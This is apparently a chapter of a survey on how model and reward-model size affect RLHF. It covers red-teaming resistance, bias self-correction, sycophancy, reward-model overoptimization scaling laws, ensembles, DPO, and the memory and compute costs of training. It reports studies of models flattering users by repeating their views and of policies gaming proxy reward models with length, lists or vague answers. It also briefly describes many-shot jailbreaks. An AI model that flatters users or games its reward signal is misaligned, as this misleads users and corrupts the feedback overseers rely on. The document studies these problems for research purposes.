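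Plain models did not become harder to attack as they grew, and size helped only in combination with RLHF. Ganguli and colleagues made the preference model the same size as the policy, so either could be responsible for the improvement. The version that selected from 16 responses was the hardest to attack overall, even at 2.7B, so a 2.7B preference model could already pick out safe responses (often evasive ones). The 2.7B RLHF policy was trained against a preference model of the same size but did worse. Its weakness therefore probably came from the policy or its training.

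Later work on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, does not show that larger models are generally more resistant. Canale cites one study that found no relation between size and resistance within model families from 7B to 70B parameters. In another study, attackers who filled the prompt with examples of bad behaviour needed fewer examples to succeed against larger models.

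### Reducing bias on request

In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested whether models could avoid bias when asked to. They varied model size and the amount of RLHF separately, testing eight sizes from 810M to 175B parameters at points between 50 and 1,000 RLHF steps.

One test used questions with too little information to answer. For example, a grandfather and his grandson are trying to book a taxi, and the model is asked which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The right answer is that nobody can tell, while choosing the grandfather follows a stereotype. Without any instruction, the bias score stayed near 0 until models reached 22B parameters, then rose to about 0.20 in larger ones (a score of 1 means every answer follows a stereotype). Asking the 175B model to avoid stereotypes reduced its score by about 43%,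 and also asking it to reason in writing before answering brought the total reduction to about 84%.

Ganguli and colleagues concluded that the ability to correct bias emerges at 22B parameters. However, the smaller models showed almost no bias on this test, so it could not measure whether they were able to correct it.

A test of gender bias gives better evidence. Models filled in missing pronouns in sentences about occupations. Without instructions, the correlation between their choices and real employment patterns was about 0.6 at every size. An instruction to avoid stereotypes lowered the correlation only in models with 22B or more parameters.

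The effect of more RLHF varied by test. In the 175B model, it reduced bias on the taxi-style questions, especially with the instruction, but had no clear effect on the choice of pronouns. In a third test, the model advised a law professor on whether to admit students who differed only in race. When instructed to be fair, it was 15% less likely to recommend Black students after 50 steps of RLHF and 10% more likely after 1,000. Every model had at least 50 steps, so the experiment didn't test whether a large model could follow these instructions without RLHF.

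Later papers dispute the threshold and the interpretation. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) argues that the ability is not limited to large models. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) argues that models are not morally sensitive and do not use outside feedback effectively when they correct themselves.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic tested for it with opinion questions in which the user first revealed a view. Larger models, up to 52B parameters, repeated the user's view more often. RLHF did not reduce the tendency and sometimes increased it.

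Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, repeated the test on Google's PaLM models, using questions on politics, philosophy and language research. Sycophancy rose by 19.8% from 8B to 62B and by another 10.0% from 62B to 540B. These base models had not been trained with RLHF, so it could not have caused the trend. Instruction tuning, a form of supervised training on many tasks, raised sycophancy in the 8B model by 26.0%, more than either increase in size did. The researchers did not know why size mattered, but larger models may be better at working out which answer matches the user's opinion.

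Recent evidence shows the opposite trend for questions that have a right answer. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 14 models on about 42,000 factual questions. Every model became less accurate when the user suggested a wrong answer. The larger models abandoned correct answers less often, but they were no better at recovering from their own errors.

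Both trends could be real, because a larger model is more likely to know a fact and can stick to it, but a question of opinion has no such fact. However, the 2026 models are also newer and were trained differently, so the type of question may not be the only reason for the change.

Other recent results are mixed:

- *SyPS* (2026) measured how much social cues in a prompt changed models' answers. A 70B model was the least sensitive, but models between 7B and 14B varied widely.
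- Among small models that read images as well as text, *SycoPhantasy* (2026) found that sycophancy fell steeply with size.
- *How Scaling VLMs Trades Cognitive Biases* (2025) also tested models that read images, and found that total sycophancy rose with size in most of them.
- Canale measured how much training it took to correct sycophancy in Qwen models from 0.5B to 72B. The amount grew almost in proportion to size, but the estimate was too uncertain to settle whether larger models are harder to correct relative to their size.

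*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared 102 models from 17 companies and found no upward trend in sycophancy by release date. The comparison does not isolate the effect of size, since newer models also differ in their training.

Preference training can increase sycophancy even when model size stays the same. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) trained a model with DPO on different amounts of data and found that sycophancy grew with the number of comparisons. It took at least 75,000 comparisons to reach the level of the fully trained model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how human feedback that favours agreement over accuracy can teach the policy to agree. A larger reward model would not fix this bias and might learn it more accurately.

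## Reward-model size and overoptimization: the scaling laws of 2022 to 2026

Anthropic's split-data test could show that a policy had started to exploit its preference model, but not when this would happen in another run or how much a larger preference model would help. Later in 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI looked for formulas to predict both, using a reward model in place of people.

### The gold and proxy reward models

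The experiment had four steps:

1. InstructGPT's 6B reward model served as the gold reward model.
2. A GPT-3 policy, fine-tuned on InstructGPT's example responses, wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts. The response with the higher gold score always counted as the preferred one. This gave 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers kept 10% of them for testing.
3. Proxy reward models with 3M to 3B parameters learned from the other 90,000. (Two even smaller proxies did little better than chance, so the researchers left them out.)
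4. The researchers optimized a 1.2B policy against each proxy, using either best-of-N sampling or PPO, and recorded the gold score along the way.

Gao and colleagues set the starting policy's average score to 0 and measured gold reward in standard deviations. They left out the KL penalty in most PPO runs, so the policy was not penalized for moving away from its starting point as it optimized the proxy reward.

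One test prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 responses, a 12M proxy reward model scored "A sponge" highest. Out of 100, it scored a muddled description of a tornado highest. Between the two selected responses, the proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, but the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Scores on a single prompt are noisy, but the gold reward averaged over many prompts follows a smooth curve that rises and then falls.

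### The two fitted curves

Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. For best-of-N, the KL divergence depends only on the number of samples and equals $\log N - (N-1)/N$. Choosing the best of 1,000 responses gives a KL divergence of 5.9 and a $d$ of about 2.4, while choosing the best of 60,000 gives a KL divergence of 10 and a $d$ of about 3.2.

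Two formulas fitted the gold reward $R$:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Each method has its own coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which come from fitting the curve. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL-penalty constant.) Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how much gold reward the policy gains early on, and $\beta$ describes how strongly overoptimization reduces that reward later.

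The researchers chose the best-of-N formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 samples, then extended the experiment to 60,000, and the curve continued as predicted. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$ and probably fails near the start of training, but the alternatives they tried either predicted later training worse or needed an extra coefficient.

The best-of-N curve is a parabola, $\alpha d - \beta d^2$, so its peak is easy to find. The slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, which reaches zero at

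$$d = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad \text{where} \qquad R = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

With invented coefficients of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gold reward peaks at 1 when $d = 2$, and all the improvement is gone by $d = 4$. Halving $\beta$ to 0.125 doubles the peak to 2 and moves it to $d = 4$.

| Responses to choose from | Gold reward, $\beta = 0.25$ | Gold reward, $\beta = 0.125$ |
|---|---|---|
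| About 150 ($d = 2$) | 1.00 (peak) | 1.50 |
| 1,000 ($d \approx 2.4$) | 0.95 | 1.69 |
| 60,000 ($d \approx 3.2$) | 0.66 | 1.91 |
| About 24 million ($d = 4$) | 0 | 2.00 (peak) |

In this example, the better reward model provides half its benefit with no extra optimization, and nearly all of the rest by 60,000 samples. Reaching the peak would take far more samples than anyone would pay to generate.

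For reinforcement learning, the same calculation gives a peak of height $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The peak is very sensitive to $\beta$. With $\alpha = 1$, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the peak from 1.36 to 1.79 and moves it from $d = 2.7$ to $d = 4.5$.

### What a larger reward model changes

Gao and colleagues found that $\beta$ falls smoothly as the reward model grows, roughly with the logarithm of its size. For best-of-N, $\alpha$ also changes smoothly. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fit the curves well at every reward-model size.

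At $d = 1$ the logarithm is zero, so the fitted gold reward equals the constant $\alpha$, whatever the reward model's size. Larger reward models produce a higher gold reward only as the policy moves further from its starting point. A lab that trains its policy lightly should therefore gain less from a large reward model than one that trains it heavily.

The researchers connect the two coefficients to two kinds of error. The first, which they associate with $\alpha$, arises because the proxy score is partly noise, so optimization partly selects responses that the proxy overrates. This makes the gains smaller than the proxy predicts, but under simple assumptions it can't make the gold reward fall. The second, which they associate mainly with $\beta$, occurs on responses unlike anything in the proxy's training data, and it causes the gold reward to fall. For example, if longer answers were always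 better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. The researchers therefore interpret the decrease in $\beta$ as a sign that larger reward models score unfamiliar text more accurately.

In a test with a 1.2B policy and a 1.2B reward model, the KL penalty did not raise the peak gold reward. It only changed how far the policy moved along the same gold-reward curve, so it could stop training near the peak, as ending the run early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also warn against using KL divergence to compare PPO with best-of-N, since PPO moves much further from the starting policy for the same improvement.

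### More comparisons instead of more parameters

More data also reduced overoptimization, though the coefficients followed no clean trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance, and larger models needed almost as many comparisons as smaller ones to do better. Above that threshold, larger models generally improved faster with each additional comparison.

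Training on new comparisons improved the reward models much more than repeating the same ones. Averaged over reward-model sizes, the loss on held-out data was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons (random guessing gives 0.693). Four passes over the same 2,000 lowered it to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same held-out loss would be equally robust to overoptimization, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more data. They found only weak evidence for this. If it is true, a lab could add whichever is cheaper, parameters or data.

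Labs can also collect fresh comparisons during training and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues did not test this, but they worked out what their formula predicts if a lab splits the run into $k$ equal stages and trains a new reward model for each. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances $d$ add up across stages, the final gold reward is $\beta d \log k$ higher than without retraining. This gain is proportional to $\beta$, which is larger for small reward models, so retraining should help them most.

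### Larger policies gained less but did not overoptimize sooner

Gao and colleagues compared 1.2B and 6B policies and found that the larger one started better, improved less and peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The results were similar with 12M and 3B reward models. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same for both policies, so the larger one did not exploit the reward model more. After the same number of training steps, the 6B policy had a lower KL divergence than the 1.2B policy.

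Gao and colleagues suggest a possible explanation that treats RLHF as Bayesian inference. The starting policy is the prior, and the reward determines how much to raise or lower the probability of each response, as in the exact solution from which DPO is derived. A larger policy would then be a better prior, because it would better model how people write good responses, but it would not optimize any harder against the reward model.

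Two policy sizes, only five times apart, are weak evidence that the result holds generally. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found that larger policies peaked earlier when the reward models reasoned in writing, though they measured this in training steps rather than KL divergence. If the result did hold generally, a lab could save compute by finding a safe KL divergence on a small policy and using it for a large one.

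### The limits of a synthetic gold standard

The riddle about holes also shows the main weakness of the design. The response that the proxy scored highest out of 30,000 described a pothole as a structural weakness that lets water in and damages vehicles. The gold model gave this response a score of 0.55, higher than its score for "A sponge", so the experiment counts it as an improvement.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their results leave out the mismatch between the gold model and what people want. The proxies and the gold model both use GPT-3's architecture, so they may share mistakes that the experiment can't detect. The gold model's labels were perfectly consistent, unlike those of InstructGPT's contractors. The largest proxy was half the size of the gold model, so the trend may not continue for reward models as capable as the source of their labels.

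Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, came closer to real conditions by training reward models on human comparisons. The Google researchers pretrained T5 language models with 220M, 770M and 3B parameters, turned them into reward models using part of Anthropic's helpfulness data, and trained a small PaLM 2 policy against each. A larger T5 reward model then scored the results. Its average scores for policies trained against a single reward model were:

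| KL penalty | 220M reward model | 770M reward model | 3B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (strong) | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.48 | 1.59 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.83 | 2.02 |
| 0.025 (weak) | −0.35 | 1.51 | 2.32 |

Gao's curves predict this pattern. With a strong penalty, the policy stays close to its starting point, and a reward model 14 times as large adds little. With a weak penalty, the policy trained against the 220M reward model collapses, the one trained against the 770M model is past its best, and the one trained against the 3B model is still improving.

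On held-out comparisons, reward models of the same three sizes were 66.7%, 68.5% and 69.2% accurate. They differed by only 2.5 points in accuracy but very widely in how hard the researchers could train the policy against them.

The T5 scorer was trained on the same human comparisons as the reward models, so it may make the same errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore used PaLM 2 Large, which was not trained on those comparisons, to judge policies trained against the 3B reward models. Its judgments showed more overoptimization than the T5 scores did. Gao's gold model may also understate overoptimization, because it is closely related to the proxies.

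### Ensembles of small reward models

A larger reward model needs a larger pretrained model to start from. An ensemble avoids this by combining the scores of several small reward models. If the models make different mistakes, the others won't overrate the same responses that one does.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested the idea in Gao's set-up with open models. A 7B gold model supplied the labels, and the proxies had 7M, 44M or 1.3B parameters. The policy had 1.4B. In some experiments the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same data, with different random starting values for the output layer and a different data order. They combined the five scores in three ways:

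- the mean
- the lowest score
- the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance, which lowers the score when the models disagree

Suppose four reward models give a response 2 points and the fifth mistakenly gives it 7. Averaging the scores gives 3, so the fifth model's error still increases the policy's reward. Taking the lowest score gives 2. The variance is 4, so subtracting half of it from the mean gives 1.

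With 44M-parameter reward models, ensembles raised the final gold reward from best-of-N by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The two cautious methods of combining the ensemble's scores showed no overoptimization up to 12,500 samples, while averaging them led to overoptimization on noisy labels. In PPO, the cautious methods prevented overoptimization only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which made the policy noticeably worse.

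Ensembles also helped with larger reward models. In best-of-N with noisy labels and the variance penalty, responses chosen by an ensemble of 7M models beat those chosen by single 7M models 61% of the time, compared with 74% for 1.3B models. Coste and colleagues conclude that the gains from ensembles and from size add together. However, these win rates compare each ensemble with single models the same size as its members, so they don't show whether five small reward models can replace a large one.

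Eisenstein and colleagues' results allow that comparison. They built one kind of ensemble from five separately pretrained models, and another kind, which takes less compute, by fine-tuning one pretrained model five separate times. The table shows results for the first kind, with the five scores averaged. Win rates are against the starting policy, as judged by the larger T5 model, and the RLHF scores are the best that each reward model or ensemble achieved at any KL penalty tested.

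| Test | Five 220M | One 770M | Five 770M | One 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, best-of-64 | 72.1% | 79.2% | 85.0% | 85.3% |
| Dialogue, best-of-32 | 75.2% | 75.9% | 79.2% | 77.9% |
| Summaries, RLHF score | −0.34 | 1.51 | 2.04 | 1.73 |
| Dialogue, RLHF score | 1.75 | 1.83 | 2.29 | 2.32 |

Five 220M reward models have 1.1B parameters in total, but they did worse than a single 770M model on every test, and much worse in RLHF for summarisation. Five 770M models roughly matched a single 3B model and clearly beat it in one case. But they have 3.85B parameters in total, and each has to be pretrained separately, so they save no money. Fine-tuning five copies of one pretrained 770M model would be cheaper, but that ensemble did slightly worse than one 3B model on all four tests (for example, 81.4% against 85.3% on best-of-64 summaries).

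Ensembles also can't correct mistakes that all their members make. After RLHF with an ensemble of 770M models, about half of the dialogue responses were lists, compared with 8% in the human data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the source text. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became short and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong. Every member rewarded these patterns. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes this mathematically, with independent errors averaging out as an ensemble grows and the policy converging on whatever bias the members share.

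The ensemble experiments also suggest that reward models with the same held-out loss can differ in robustness. Coste and colleagues trained five 44M reward models that differed only in random seed and had similar losses. Some overoptimized, while the one with the highest loss did not. Eisenstein and colleagues found that increasing model size did not remove such differences. Two 220M reward models from separate pretraining runs picked the same summary out of 64 only 30% of the time, and two 3B models only 26%. Researchers who train only one reward model of each size could easily mistake a difference between seeds for an effect of size.

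Some designs use less memory. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a single 1.3B reward model with three output layers, each giving its own score. This design reduced overoptimization compared with ordinary PPO, as measured with a 6.7B gold model.

### Overoptimization without a reward model

DPO can overoptimize even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven settings for how far the model could move from its starting point. In place of a gold reward, they used the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the models' summaries to those in the dataset.

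For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. When the researchers let the 6.9B model move far from its starting point, it often did best a quarter of the way through its first pass over the data and then got worse. Gao's reinforcement-learning formula fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$, the shape of Gao's best-of-N curve, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula, so the results don't favour either of his formulas.

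Under the same settings, the 1B model moved much further from its starting point than the larger models, performed worse, and started to overoptimize almost immediately. The 6.9B model was less prone to overoptimization, and showed little or no overoptimization with IPO. Smaller models also relied more on response length, a crude cue. Length explained more of the variation in how much training had raised a response's probability in the 1B model than in the larger ones.

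In DPO the policy also acts as the reward model, so a 1B policy has a 1B reward model. The result therefore fits the finding by Gao and colleagues that larger reward models withstand more optimization, and it does not contradict their finding that policy size made no difference to overoptimization. The smallest model may also have done badly just because it was worse at generating text.

### The 2026 law for the amount of data

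Gao's formulas describe how gold reward depends on KL divergence and how the coefficients change with reward-model size, but not how peak gold reward depends on the number of comparisons. In September 2026, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposed that the peak grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

The reasoning starts with a simplified world where the quality of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $n$ draws is about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log n}$ above average when $n$ is large. A dataset of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ different responses and gives no information about any others. Even a perfect learner can do no better than pick the best of those that suit the prompt. If $p$ is the share of responses that suit a typical prompt and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed,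 then

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The smaller of the two terms limits the gain. If $K$ is smaller, the policy isn't making full use of the data. If the data term is smaller, moving the policy further can't raise the limit and risks overoptimization. For example, if 1% of responses suit each prompt, 100,000 comparisons support a KL divergence of about 7.6. A million comparisons support about 9.9, which raises the limit on the gain by only 14%.

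To test the law, the researchers used a 70B reward model as the gold standard and trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then had each proxy choose from up to 8,192 responses, recorded the highest gold reward at any number of samples, and fitted a straight line against four functions of $M$. For the 0.6B proxy with clean labels, the share of variation that each explained was:

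| Function of the number of comparisons $M$ | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\log M}$ | 99.2% |
| $\log M$ | 99.0% |
| $\sqrt{M}$ | 80.3% |
| $M$ | 57.1% |

The results rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. The evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$ is much weaker. Tests favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the 1.7B and 4B proxies with clean labels, but the two were statistically indistinguishable for the 0.6B proxy, and $\log M$ fitted slightly better with noisy labels.

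Either way, extra data brings sharply diminishing returns. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ from 2.53 to 3.55. Raising it by the same amount again would take about 1.2 billion comparisons.

The new law is compatible with Gao's best-of-N curve. If $\alpha$ stays fixed and $\beta$ falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\log M}$, both the height of the peak and its distance from the start grow with $\sqrt{\log M}$. The new law also lets researchers set the KL limit from the dataset size before training, whereas Gao's requires fitting a curve first. However, the new law describes only the best achievable result, not how fast the gold reward falls after the peak.

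The new law does not include reward-model size. The same shape fitted all three proxy sizes, but the researchers fitted a separate line for each, so a larger proxy could still do better with the same data. The theory also assumes that comparing some responses gives no information about the quality of others. Real reward models generalise to responses they haven't seen, and a larger model would be expected to do this better. The law is therefore a poor argument for choosing a small reward model.

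The experiment also increased the number of comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. The smallest dataset covered 2 prompts and the largest 1,000, so some of the improvement may come from more varied prompts rather than more comparisons. The researchers did not train a policy. They tested best-of-N and an idealised form of reinforcement learning that reweights a fixed set of responses, and they name policy training and human preferences as next steps.

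## 2023–2024: Why company and academic labs worked at different scales

Most of the overoptimization experiments trained policies with 1B to 7B parameters. By 2024, companies were applying human feedback to policies with 70B, 340B and 405B parameters, while academic and open-source groups mostly worked with about 1B to 13B. Cost explains much of the gap. GPU memory is the first limit for a small group, because a training run keeps several networks loaded at once.

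### How much memory a run needs

A frozen network needs about 2 bytes of memory per parameter, enough to store each weight as a 16-bit number. A network in training needs eight times as much. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on fitting large models into GPU memory, gives the breakdown for Adam, a standard training algorithm:

- 2 bytes for the weight
- 2 bytes for its gradient, which tells the algorithm how to change the weight
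- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the weight
- 8 bytes for two running averages that Adam keeps for each weight

That makes 16 bytes per parameter, a figure that *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses. A 7B network therefore takes 14 GB frozen and 112 GB in training. If every network in the run has 7B parameters, the totals are:

| Method | Networks in training | Frozen networks | Memory |
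|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Policy | None | 112 GB |
| DPO | Policy | Reference | 126 GB |
| GRPO | Policy | Reference, reward model | 140 GB |
| PPO | Policy, value model | Reference, reward model | 252 GB |

A large data-centre GPU of the period held 80 GB, so PPO at 7B needed at least four and GRPO at least two. Real runs needed more, because the table leaves out activations, the intermediate results that a network stores while it processes text. In an example from *ZeRO*, a 1.5B model needs 24 GB by the 16-byte rule and about 60 GB more for activations. Recomputing some activations instead of storing them lowers the 60 GB to about 8 GB but increases computation by a third.

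By this arithmetic, dropping the value model saves 44% of the memory. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, puts the saving at close to half. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) recommends GRPO over PPO because of this memory saving, especially for large models on limited hardware.

The same arithmetic gives the memory OpenAI saved by using a 6B reward model for InstructGPT. A 175B policy and its reference copy take 3.15 TB. Adding 6B reward and value models brings the total to about 3.3 TB, while 175B versions would bring it to 6.3 TB and raise the minimum from 41 GPUs to 79. But nearly 90% of the extra memory would go to the value model, because it is being trained, and only about 0.34 TB to the frozen reward model.

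Without a value model, memory is a much weaker reason to keep the reward model small. A lab that switches from PPO to GRPO could train a 7B policy against a 70B reward model in 266 GB, only slightly more than PPO needs when all four of its networks have 7B parameters.

### The cost of writing responses

PPO and GRPO also need the policy to generate new responses throughout training. Each token requires another pass through the policy network, while a reward model processes the finished response in a single pass. *RLHFSpec* (2025) reports that generation takes more than 68.4% of total RLHF time.

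Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *OpenRLHF*, measured 80% for a 7B Llama 2 model. They then wrote open-source software that generates faster, partly by giving the networks separate GPUs so that generation has more memory to work with. Their timings for one round of PPO on 1,024 prompts were:

| Model | GPUs | Generation | Scoring | Weight updates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 16 | 263 s | 33 s | 171 s | 471 s |
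| 70B | 32 | 2,253 s | 323 s | 1,801 s | 4,489 s |

The totals include the time to copy updated weights to the GPUs that generate responses. The 70B run used 19 times as many GPU-hours as the 7B run. One pass over 80,000 prompts, the number Hu and colleagues used in a separate test of training quality, would take about 160 GPU-hours at 7B and 3,100 at 70B. Scoring by the reward and reference models together took only about 7% of the time at either size, so a smaller reward model would have saved little time.

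Splitting Llama 2, Meta's 2023 family of open models, across GPUs slowed generation by a factor of about 20. Meta's engineers fixed the problem by gathering the weights on each machine before generation and freeing the memory afterwards. Even with this fix, one PPO step on the 70B model took about 330 seconds, so the 200 to 400 steps that Meta ran would take 18 to 37 hours.

DPO doesn't need to generate responses during training because it trains on comparisons that already exist. A lab may still need to generate the responses for those comparisons, but it can do so once, before training, on whatever hardware is available.

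### Meta's and NVIDIA's choices

*Llama 2* (2023) describes chat models with 7B, 13B, 34B and 70B parameters. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, both starting from chat model checkpoints. The paper's stated reason is that the reward model then has the chat model's knowledge. A reward model with less knowledge might favour invented facts because it couldn't identify them as false. This is an argument for giving the reward model the same knowledge as the policy, and using the same size for both is one way to do that.

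Meta also compared reward models of different sizes, up to 70B, as new preference data arrived each week. Larger models were more accurate with a similar amount of data, and accuracy was still rising when all the available data had been used. The engineers argued that, other things being equal, a more accurate reward model leads directly to a better chat model. Results from Eisenstein and colleagues the same year suggest a looser link, because small differences in accuracy went with large differences in robustness. Meta's comparison is good evidence that size improves accuracy, but it doesn't show how much more a 70B reward model improved the policy than a 7B or 13B reward model did.

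Comparing the four chat models does not isolate the effect of policy size either, because Meta trained them differently. Only the 70B model was trained with rejection sampling, in which the policy generates several responses and is then trained on the one the reward model scores highest. Meta trained the smaller models on the 70B model's selected responses, a form of distillation. It also set the KL penalty twice as high for the 7B and 13B models as for the two larger ones.

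Few academic groups could have paid for the data. Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons, and the Interconnects newsletter article *llama 2 from meta* estimates their cost at about $25 million at market rates, or roughly $18 per comparison. Many of the comparisons were also hard to learn from. The helpfulness reward model matched the annotators' choice 80.7% of the time when they had called one response significantly better, but only 54.7% when they saw almost no difference.

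A year later, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gave explicit reasons, unrelated to RLHF, for releasing models with 8B, 70B and 405B parameters. Meta's scaling laws indicated that 405B was roughly the best size for its pretraining budget. Meta trained the two smaller models for much longer than those laws recommend because this gives better performance at the same running cost. Users run a model far more often than Meta trains it, so the savings can cover the cost of the extra training.

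Meta built Llama 3's reward model on the pretrained checkpoint instead of a chat checkpoint. The reward model's size isn't given separately, but the procedure described is for the 405B model, so the reward model presumably had 405B parameters too. It didn't have to share memory with the policy's training run because it picked the best of 10 to 30 responses for each prompt before the policy trained on them. In each of six rounds, Meta trained the policy on the selected responses with SFT and then on human comparisons with DPO. Meta also tried PPO, and reports that DPO needed less compute on large models and performed better, especially at following precise instructions.

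NVIDIA is the clearest case of a company choosing the same size for its policy and reward model. *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes building both on the same 340B base. NVIDIA chose that size so that customers could run the model on one server with eight GPUs, using one byte per weight. The weights then take up 340 GB of the server's 640 GB of GPU memory. At two bytes per weight, they would need 680 GB and would not fit.

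The reward model learned from about 10,000 human-labelled examples, a tiny fraction of Meta's data. It rated each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, rather than choosing between two responses. Its score of 92.0% on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, was the best at the time. NVIDIA credits the strong base model, the quality of the data and the rating method. Without a smaller reward model trained on the same data, we can't separate the contribution of size.

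NVIDIA needed little human data because over 98% of the data for SFT and preference training was synthetic, and the reward model filtered and ranked much of it. NVIDIA then trained the policy with DPO and a variant that also uses the difference between the two responses' reward scores. Both methods can use scores computed in advance. By the 16-byte rule, PPO with four 340B networks would need about 12.2 TB of memory, compared with 6.1 TB for DPO.

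### Academic and open-source groups

A university group with four 80 GB GPUs has 320 GB of GPU memory. *Benchmarking Multi-National Value Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) used this hardware to train Llama and Qwen models from 3B to 14B with DPO. Full training of the largest, which has 14.8B parameters, would take about 266 GB before activations, and a 32B model would take 576 GB. The stated reason for choosing these models is that they are open and free for academic use.

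DPO became popular with such groups because it is simpler and cheaper, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) says it was invented for the same reason. Studies disagree about whether it produces better policies. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) found that well-tuned PPO did better, the opposite of Meta's experience with Llama 3. Hu and colleagues trained a 7B model both ways, and GPT-4 preferred the PPO version to the SFT model 63.5% of the time, compared with 60.1% for the DPO version against the same SFT model. The standard errors were 3.8 points, so the difference could easily be chance.

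Groups that switched to DPO to cut costs also stopped producing evidence about how large a reward model should be.

Software was another obstacle. In *trlX*, Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023) attributed the shortage of academic work on RLHF partly to a lack of open training software and datasets. Their library supported training on a single GPU, on one machine with several GPUs for policies up to about 20B, and on many machines for policies up to 70B. Hu and colleagues later ran PPO on a 7B model using four consumer graphics cards. One technique in their software moves Adam's data into the computer's ordinary memory. This takes 12 of the 16 bytes per trained parameter off the GPU, which would reduce the GPU memory needed for the four networks from 252 GB to 84 GB, within the 96 GB on four such cards.

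Havrilla and colleagues used their library to repeat OpenAI's summarisation experiment and part of Anthropic's dialogue work on open models. For dialogue, they trained reward models from 160M to 20B and used the most accurate one, the 6B GPT-J, to train policies from 160M to 20B. GPT-J got 72% of held-out comparisons right, more than the 20B model. This shows that a good base model can matter more than a threefold difference in size, but not that accuracy peaks at 6B, because the 20B model came from a different family. People preferred the PPO policies to SFT models of the same size at least 60% of the time, even at 160M.

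The same experiments offer another explanation for the alignment tax, because the loss in these models came from SFT. The 6.9B model's accuracy on the word-prediction test Lambada fell from 56% to 40% after SFT and was 41% after PPO. When the team skipped SFT and applied PPO directly, accuracy rose to 61%. But PPO without SFT worked only at about 6B and above, so this result can't explain the losses that Bai and colleagues found in smaller models.

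### Training adapters instead of whole models

Low-rank adapters (LoRA) let a group use a larger model without the memory to train all of it. The original weights stay frozen. Beside a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $d$ columns, the method adds the product of two thin matrices, $B$ with $d$ rows and $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows and $d$ columns, and trains only those:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $d$ is 4,096 and the rank $r$ is 8, the adapter has about 66,000 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the original matrix. Only the adapter needs gradients and Adam's running averages. A PPO run with four 7B networks would therefore need about 56 GB for the weights, plus a fraction of a gigabyte for the adapters, instead of 252 GB.

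Havrilla and colleagues found that adapters reduced memory use to a third on a 6.9B model while training 0.03% of its parameters. The researchers could also freeze about half of a model's layers without lowering the highest reward it reached, at every size from 125M to 20B. However, the models only had to write text with a positive tone, and harder tasks may need larger changes to the model.

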